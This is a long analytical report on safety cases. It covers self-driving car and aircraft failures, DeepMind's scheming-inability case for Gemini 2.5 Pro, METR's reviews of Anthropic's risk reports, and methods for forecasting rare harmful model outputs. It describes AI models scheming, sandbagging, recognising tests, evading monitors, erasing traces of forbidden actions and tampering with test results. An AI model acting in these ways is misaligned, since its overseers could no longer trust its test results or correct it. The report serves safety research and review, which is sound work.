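Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken specific safety rules while their injury statistics stayed good. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Daniel Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). California banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic.

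Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt near the Highway 101 site. It then suspended freeway driving in every market, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's failure to stop for school buses followed a similar course. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation was finished, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions. It also claimed that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse.

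These incidents refute particular claims, such as that the cars stay off closed roads, long before anyone could measure the effect on deaths. UL 4600's safety performance indicators are meant to catch this kind of failure. The repeated incidents also weaken any argument that relies on quick repairs. In Bishop's formula, the expected number of accidents is inversely proportional to the chance that engineers remove a fault after each failure, and Waymo's first attempts did not remove either fault.

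The freeway ban also limits what can be concluded from the good record on city streets. Results were similar in five areas with similar streets, but the company's approval process went wrong on freeways, a different type of road that the published crash comparison does not cover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the Boeing 737 MAX as their recent example of an accepted safety claim that proved wrong in operation. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software (MCAS) that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

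That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, pull the nose up and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail surface. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by triggering the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. In the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people, the sensor failure also set off several other warnings that the pilots had to make sense of all at once.

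Under the certification guidance, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Assuming that pilots would recover therefore raised the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000. If the sensor failed once in 100,000 hours, pilots could fail to recover in only one of every 10,000 emergencies to keep crashes below one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, Boeing would have needed 30,000 realistic simulator sessions without a crash to support that figure. If pilots recovered 99 times out of 100, there would be one crash in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit.

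After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots which procedure to follow, so the aircraft kept flying on the same assumption. The FAA's analysis, which a congressional committee later published, estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The second crash came four months after the order.

### Cruise's collision in October 2023

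Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed because one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after hitting her. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. General Motors shut down the robotaxi business in late 2024, as Futurism's *Wreck Less* recounts.

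The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor crash of that kind, the car was supposed to clear the lane, because a stationary car in traffic endangers others. Cruise failed to control the hazard of the car moving off with a person underneath, and this fallback manoeuvre made the person's injuries worse. It is unclear from Cruise's recall notice whether the engineers had overlooked this hazard or had relied on the software to recognise it.

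Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show by driving that such collisions are rarer than that, a company would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without one. Waymo's whole driverless record is near the top of that range. Engineers doing a hazard analysis could have found the problem much sooner by asking when it would be dangerous for the car to move after a crash. Although Cruise's safety argument failed, the collision supports Koopman's view that engineers have to look for rare hazards instead of waiting to encounter them.

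Crash statistics could not have settled whether Cruise was safe overall. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable crashes of its driverless cars in 2023, but without published mileage they could not calculate a crash rate.

### How often certified claims prove false

Aviation has the best records for finding out how often accepted safety arguments are wrong, because the FAA issues several hundred airworthiness directives a year to correct dangerous flaws in certified aircraft. A few famous failures, including the Nimrod, do not show that frequency.

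The number of directives doesn't show how many safety claims were false, because many directives deal with cracks, corrosion or manufacturing errors, and a single design flaw may lead to several. Each aircraft also depends on thousands of claims, most of which never cause trouble. To estimate how often claims are false, an analyst would have to trace each directive back to the claim it contradicted, then count the similar claims that had held up over a comparable amount of flying. The analysis of directives that Strigini announced in 2025 could identify the contradicted claims, but counting the others requires access to the manufacturers' safety assessments.

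The Boeing 787's batteries could be one entry in such a record. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, and the whole fleet had still flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about one in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that vented smoke outside.

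The 787's observed failure rate was at least 200 times the predicted rate, and the fleet was grounded, but nobody died. An assessor using the doubt formula needs both the failure rate and the death toll, because recording the 787 and the 737 MAX only as two false claims would omit that 346 people died in the 737 MAX crashes.

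## How frontier AI safety cases argue, and what outside reviewers found

Boeing discovered its mistake about the 787's batteries before anyone died, but developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) cannot count on doing the same. They worry about a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, or one that works against its own developer, and a single event of that kind might kill thousands of people. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues used an illustrative threshold, calling the risk unacceptable if a model had a one in 10 million or greater chance per year of causing an event that killed at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years without such an event to show that a model's risk was below that threshold.

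### Why AI developers took up safety cases

By 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities. In a typical framework, the company names capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, sets a threshold for each, and plans extra precautions for any model that crosses one. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to justify those thresholds. They also liked that safety cases let a developer use a new safety technique without waiting for a rule change.

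*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) made a similar proposal for deciding whether to deploy a model in a particular setting for a limited period. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to this early work when they added safety cases to their frameworks, and that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built templates on it.

A chatbot has no equivalent of an operational design domain, since anyone with a free account can ask it for anything. Buhl and colleagues therefore adapted the method, limiting their example by the model's abilities instead of by where people use it. The case allows for the improvement they would expect from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. If the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

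### How an inability argument avoids a failure rate

Their example is an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm in question. The attraction is easy to see if the rate of harm is split into two factors:

harmful events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and attempts something dangerous in one of every 10 million. That comes to 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. To show that the attempt rate is low enough, a developer would have to observe an enormous amount of realistic use and recognise attempts that the model was trying to hide. But if the model cannot do the dangerous thing, every attempt will fail, so the attempt rate does not matter, however many requests the model answers.

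Bertolino and Strigini's probability of perfection has the same advantage, but it mainly suits programs simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Nobody can check a large language model that thoroughly, so its developer has to rely mostly on the tests it fails to infer what it cannot do.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, which proves that the model has the ability it tests for. The model may lack the ability, it may have failed on purpose (which AI researchers call sandbagging), or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. A developer making an inability argument must therefore estimate how likely a dangerous model would be to fail all the tests, instead of how often the model causes harm in use.

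### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a full argument of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way when people inside the company used it, even if its aims were bad. The argument has two premises:

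1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. A model has situational awareness if it has information about itself and its deployment, can use that information to pursue its goals, and searches for more. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

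DeepMind set the stealth requirement so high by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company watches its AI at least as closely as its staff, a scheming model would need similar skill. For situational awareness, DeepMind relied on earlier writing about how a model might deceive its overseers, which would be difficult for a model unaware that it had overseers.

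DeepMind supported the second premise with 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two of the stealth tests were the most informative. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and then remove the traces. In the other, it had to word prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both. A third stealth test involved breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, and a fourth concerned patterns of oversight. In the fifth, models tried to influence people's decisions covertly and succeeded without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

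The situational awareness tests were less varied. In nine of the 11, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. DeepMind concluded that a model which did not succeed on these tests was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months.

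The second premise requires only one missing ability, so if the stealth tests were misleading, the awareness tests could still support the conclusion, much as one of a reactor's two protection systems can back up the other. But a model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would defeat both sets of tests at once. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible and did not rule it out.

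### What the external review found

Six people reviewed this case in April 2026 as if it were the basis for a decision to deploy the model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it purely as research, so their standard may have been stricter than the one DeepMind meant the case to meet. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they listed for its logic, though it had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

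Some of the problems were with how the case defined its scope. DeepMind's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers far more than scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

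For each claim, the reviewers then asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
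| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The bottom row matters most for safety but has the least support, partly because similar tests provide little independent evidence. The reviewers counted the 11 awareness tests as roughly three distinct ones. A model that could do a quarter of all such tasks would have a 4% chance of failing all 11 tests if they were independent, but a 42% chance of failing all three.

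DeepMind also tested mainly the model itself, but employees would use it with added instructions, memory, tools and access to other systems, which can provide what the model lacks. For example, an engineer might paste a description of the company's monitoring into a request, giving the model information it had failed to discover in the tests. A series of harmless-looking actions, each approved separately, might also add up to something that no monitor detects, even if the model is not especially stealthy.

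The reviewers' main objection to the first premise was that people under ordinary oversight have caused enormous damage without being stealthy. In two such cases, a single bad change got through the normal checks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and losses in the UK alone may have exceeded $2 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

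Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts against the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's text is about scheming. I don't think a defender can save the premise by replying that a company hardly needs to worry about a schemer that can do no more than make mistakes.

To do deliberate damage, a model would need to get only one harmful change past a reviewer, and that change could look like an honest mistake.

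The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, in which they argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause harm. In the first, they criticize the reliance on tests, citing sandbagging and the narrow range of tasks. They add that behavioral tests cannot distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware and chooses not to act. The reviewers also argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁹, and that no known method can establish such a low probability by testing a system from the outside.

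Although the inability argument was supposed to make a failure rate unnecessary, DeepMind still had to show that a dangerous model would be very unlikely to fail its tests. Sixteen overlapping tests cannot show that this probability is anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

In the second counter-case, the reviewers challenge the analogy with employees. AI models work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and the people checking the work tend to relax once they trust a system. The problem becomes circular if the model helps to write the software that will monitor its successors.

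The third counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. A company may change the model after testing it, or cut back on oversight under commercial pressure. The testing software may contain errors, and a model with access to it could tamper with the results.

The team thought its structured method was useful, but much of the review's value seems to have come from the reviewers themselves. The team reported that members had already noticed many of the concerns when they first read the paper on their own, a week after studying the method. Those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more of them.

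### Whether these cases leave out design and development

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make a broader version of the third objection, arguing that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs for a finished model, arguing that it is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong.

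Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for instance by checking what a bird strike does to them, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made long before the tests. The equivalent for a language model might be to change its training so that it never learns much about biological weapons, or to consider the dangers of a new design before building it. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who skip these steps cannot cite the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a reason to use them for AI.

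The early AI papers gave the issue some attention. Buhl and colleagues noted that developers in some industries begin a safety case before they build the system and update it throughout the system's life. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, but thought their approach could also help a company decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but consider them too brief.

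Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a more practical answer. It claims, among other things, that the processes used to train the company's models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developer's across many situations. This is an argument about development, so the charge does not apply equally to every company. But "somewhat unlikely" is a modest conclusion, and it illustrates a difficulty that Feakins and colleagues' comparison with engines leaves out. Nobody can yet explain why a training process gave a model one set of aims and not another in the way an engineer can explain why a turbine blade will survive a bird strike.

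Design decisions can support an inability argument more directly. If a developer removed the most dangerous biology from the training data, its model's failure on biology tests is easier to believe, because the missing data is a separate reason to think the model lacks that knowledge. Developers have no comparable step for stealth or situational awareness. According to DeepMind's reviewers, both draw on skills that make a model useful, such as planning, creativity and understanding what other people believe. A developer will probably try to improve these skills in the months after arguing that its model lacks them.

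### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has made such arguments over several generations of models. It wrote its first report in 2025 as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety framework. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since then. METR's agreement in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already rested partly on the limited capabilities of the models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

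In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence about a model's aims, much as sandbagging weakens evidence about its abilities.

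The next review, in May, covered the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's own entry-level researchers, it could not automate research in any field. By then the model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

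Such a survey can support only a weak conclusion. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said the model could not do the job, up to 17% of the staff might have disagreed (at 95% confidence). All 16 might also have been wrong. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that a model could greatly speed up AI research, and so create some of the same danger, well before it could do all of the work.

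METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Part of the missing support therefore came from operating experience, which Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model.

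Testing became less decisive with the next models. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend of earlier models. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests and relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

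A trend can support a claim about what a model cannot do, but it is weaker evidence than a test the model has failed, because the inference assumes that the new model will not depart from the trend. Relying on a trend also leaves outsiders more dependent on the developer. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, sees this as a general problem and complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that when a model does well on tests of its aims, it is hard to know whether training has just taught it to pass them.

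### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's argument begins with the inability claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is more cautious than DeepMind's "could not", and Anthropic lists among the limitations that it may have underestimated those capabilities.

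The rest of the argument is meant to hold even if that claim is wrong. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped its notice. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their aims. None supports more than "unlikely" by itself. Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are independent enough, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine more than one of them, since Anthropic's impression of its earlier models presumably also came partly from testing.

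On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

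So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected most of the argument for it. If the models become capable enough to do serious damage covertly, the reviewers' main reason for agreeing will no longer hold, and they did not think the other reasons were strong enough to replace it. The review was also fairly limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

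Two weeks later METR published its findings on automated research, for which Anthropic had given it much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's framework. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

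Readers cannot fully check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, much as the public has to trust the assessor of a self-driving car's safety case.

Faster progress also shortens the time any inability argument remains valid. DeepMind allowed four months for Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors. A safety margin that would have lasted that long at the old pace lasts two months if models improve twice as fast. The review of DeepMind's case took three months, so at that speed the argument could stop being valid before reviewers finished.

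Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working eventually. For more capable models, they suggested that developers could argue that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one. Unlike an inability argument, both arguments concede that the model could cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to show how rarely the safeguards would fail or how rarely the model would try.

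## Whether a frontier AI safety case can support a probability of catastrophe

How often a model would try to cause a catastrophe and how often its safeguards would fail are both failure rates. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and the model never behaves dangerously. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the model does so less than 3 times in 10,000. But a popular model may answer a billion queries a day, so this bound still allows 300,000 occurrences a day. Lowering the bound to three a day would take a billion tests with no dangerous behavior.

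A car company has the same problem when it compares its test miles with the miles a large fleet will drive. Some solutions proposed for cars also work for AI models, but catastrophes are harder to deal with than crashes.

### How AI models differ from cars

Queries accumulate much faster than miles. RAND's 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, while a model answering a billion queries a day handles 275 million in under seven hours. If a harm is frequent and easy to see, the model's developer can measure its rate within days of release. But if monitoring catches only one harmful answer in 100, a day without detections is compatible with about 300 harmful answers rather than three.

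This speed does not help with catastrophes, because society cares how many happen per year. Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of a one in 10 million chance per year, which at a billion queries a day means one catastrophe in 3.65 × 10¹⁸ queries. A year without a catastrophe would support a bound of about one in 10¹¹ queries, which is roughly 30 million times too weak. Attracting more users would not help, because the permitted rate per query falls in proportion to the number of queries per year.

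Another difference is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or three million occurrences a day. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

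In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers try to make tests more realistic by having a new model write the next reply in past users' conversations. The model then suspects a test about as often as it does in real use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. They report that where the rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across the releases they studied, the method was less useful for smaller changes, beating a forecast of no change in only three of nine categories.

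Replaying conversations makes a test more representative, but the rule of three still applies. A million replies without a failure would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day for a model that gives a billion replies a day. Old conversations also cannot include requests that people will make only after they learn what the new model can do.

Developers replace their models within months, so each one has a short record. If a model has been used for four months without a catastrophe, the upper bound from that record alone is nine catastrophes a year. Software updates create a similar problem for cars, but an updated car can do about as much damage as before. A new AI model is usually more capable than the last, and years of safe use of models that could not cause a catastrophe are little evidence about one that can. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly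 because of their limited capabilities, so the record so far may be little evidence about more capable models.

Catastrophes may also come without smaller accidents first. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, gives an example in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*. A copy of a future model might, very occasionally, turn hostile to humans and then send all the other copies the argument that convinced it. Tests could easily miss something so rare, and every copy might become hostile before there were any isolated incidents to learn from. The rule of three assumes that one failure does not cause others, so it would not apply.

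Clymer's solution is to use a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. As with a reactor's two protection systems, someone must still find out how often the models fail together.

Misuse probably gives more warning than scheming. People who want help with a weapon have to get past the model's safeguards, and a company can count their attempts. Clymer thinks developers could already provide high assurance against some misuse, because skilled testers have spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards and the company can watch black markets for methods that get past them. Developers may therefore be able to defend a probability of catastrophe from misuse sooner than one from scheming.

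### Putting a probability on the argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues looked for a number in the safety case itself by applying Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They examined one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect any new kind of attack that used AI and take the model offline within seven days.

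That claim has three parts. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within five, and it shuts the model down within one more. Each part depends on some evidence and on an assumption about what the evidence means. The seventh element is the assumption that the three parts together are enough. If the elements are independent and equally likely to be true, then for 95% confidence in the whole claim

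c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.993

Each element therefore needs 99.3% confidence. A case with 100 elements would need 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that sure of claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a model that earns the company money. When they tried lower figures, with 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three pieces of evidence, confidence in the whole claim fell to about 20%.

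Part of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. Every extra claim lowers the product, so a more thorough safety case scores worse. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim would instead raise its probability. If either of two independent arguments is enough to establish a claim, and each has a 90% chance of being right, the claim has a 99% chance of being true. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that other structures might do better than the one they tested.

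They got probabilities for individual claims from their Delphi panel, 50 copies of the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini playing 40 kinds of expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies had up to five rounds to agree. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting website Metaculus.

Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was valid. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including the possibility that developers would have a reason not to shut a model down. The estimate for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. The estimates changed little when the researchers repeated the procedure, but the panel was made up of 50 copies of one model, which can share the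 same mistake.

Good calibration on 100 ordinary questions also gives only weak support to the extreme probabilities that a safety case needs. To check that claims rated 99.3% likely are true that often, a researcher would need about 430 such claims, and all of them would have to be true. Barrett and colleagues concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult, but that trying can improve a safety case by exposing its weakest claims.

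### Forecasting rare behaviour

Other researchers estimate how often the model itself misbehaves. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives each word in the answer, without waiting for the answer to appear.

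They found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably as the number of queries increases. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q, then for large n

−ln Q ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

The method estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest values in the test, then uses the formula to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
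|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 (measured) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 (forecast) |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 50 (forecast) |

A model that looks very safe in testing could therefore face a query in deployment that makes it misbehave one time in 50. The forecast also magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 50,000, the forecast rate would be about 1 in 12.

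Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of settings, their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one did so 72% of the time. This difference is important because underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

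These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a factor of 50 is a large error in a safety case. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They assumed that deployment queries resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries until something works.

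In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given query harmfully. They use importance sampling, as DNV does for cars, by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples to match this.

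They also found that testing each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it was given each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a careful estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

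Angell and colleagues use an automated judge to classify answers as harmful or harmless. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a failure rate of one in 10,000. Measuring rarer behaviour therefore requires a more accurate judge.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) warns that for the rarest events, existing methods can be biased or return an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

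Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give the probability of a harmful answer, not of a catastrophe. If a model answered a billion queries a day and one in a billion answers was dangerous, it would give 365 dangerous answers a year. The risk of catastrophe would stay within the limit of one in 10 million per year only if each of those answers had at most a one in 3.65 billion chance of leading to one. Carmakers can use crash data to estimate how often needless braking injures someone, but nobody has comparable data on how often an answer about a pathogen leads to mass deaths.

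Scheming is even harder to forecast, because a scheming model might misbehave only when it saw a real opportunity to achieve its aims. If none of the test queries offered such an opportunity, even the worst of them would be a poor guide to what the model would do when it had one.

### Whether to demand a number

Some researchers think developers must produce numbers anyway. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could mean many failures. It argues that nobody can decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable without quantitative estimates. Barrett and colleagues add that an executive who hears only that the risk is "acceptable" cannot tell how confident the developers are or whether they should do more work.

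Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to establish that an argument is sound before they put a probability on it. Suppose a safety case never considers that someone might steal the model. Reviewers could give every stated claim a 99% probability and arrive at a high overall probability that ignores theft. If they first check whether the claims imply the conclusion, they have a chance to notice the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the methods for calculating confidence in a whole case "fairly weak".

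They accept numbers inside a claim, such as a maximum failure rate, as long as the evidence supports them. But where possible they prefer an argument that makes the probability unnecessary. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough of the right material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation showing that such an explosion is unlikely.

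An inability argument for an AI model has the same form, but it relies mostly on testing the model from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests provide "very low confidence". In their view, the field lacks theories for getting "from something measured to something useful".

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. Under the doubt formula, the chance of a catastrophe if they are wrong would have to be at most 2 in a million per year to meet the limit of one in 10 million. If they can only defend a figure of 10% for that chance, the bound on the overall risk is 0.5% per year, 50,000 times the limit.

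A figure of 0.5% could still be useful to a government deciding whether to allow the model. Developers should therefore give numbers, but report their doubt and their worst case separately so that others can challenge each. Being 95% confident in a safety claim does not mean that the risk of catastrophe is very small.

Clymer thinks that even for superintelligent AI, a couple of years of careful research might justify 90% or 95% confidence. He argues that people could trust one AI system, which would help establish that a more capable one is safe, and so on. If this chain had ten independent steps, each 99% reliable, it would be about 90% reliable overall, leaving about a one in ten chance that the assurance was wrong. Clymer does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years.

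### Reporting evidence instead of arguing for safety

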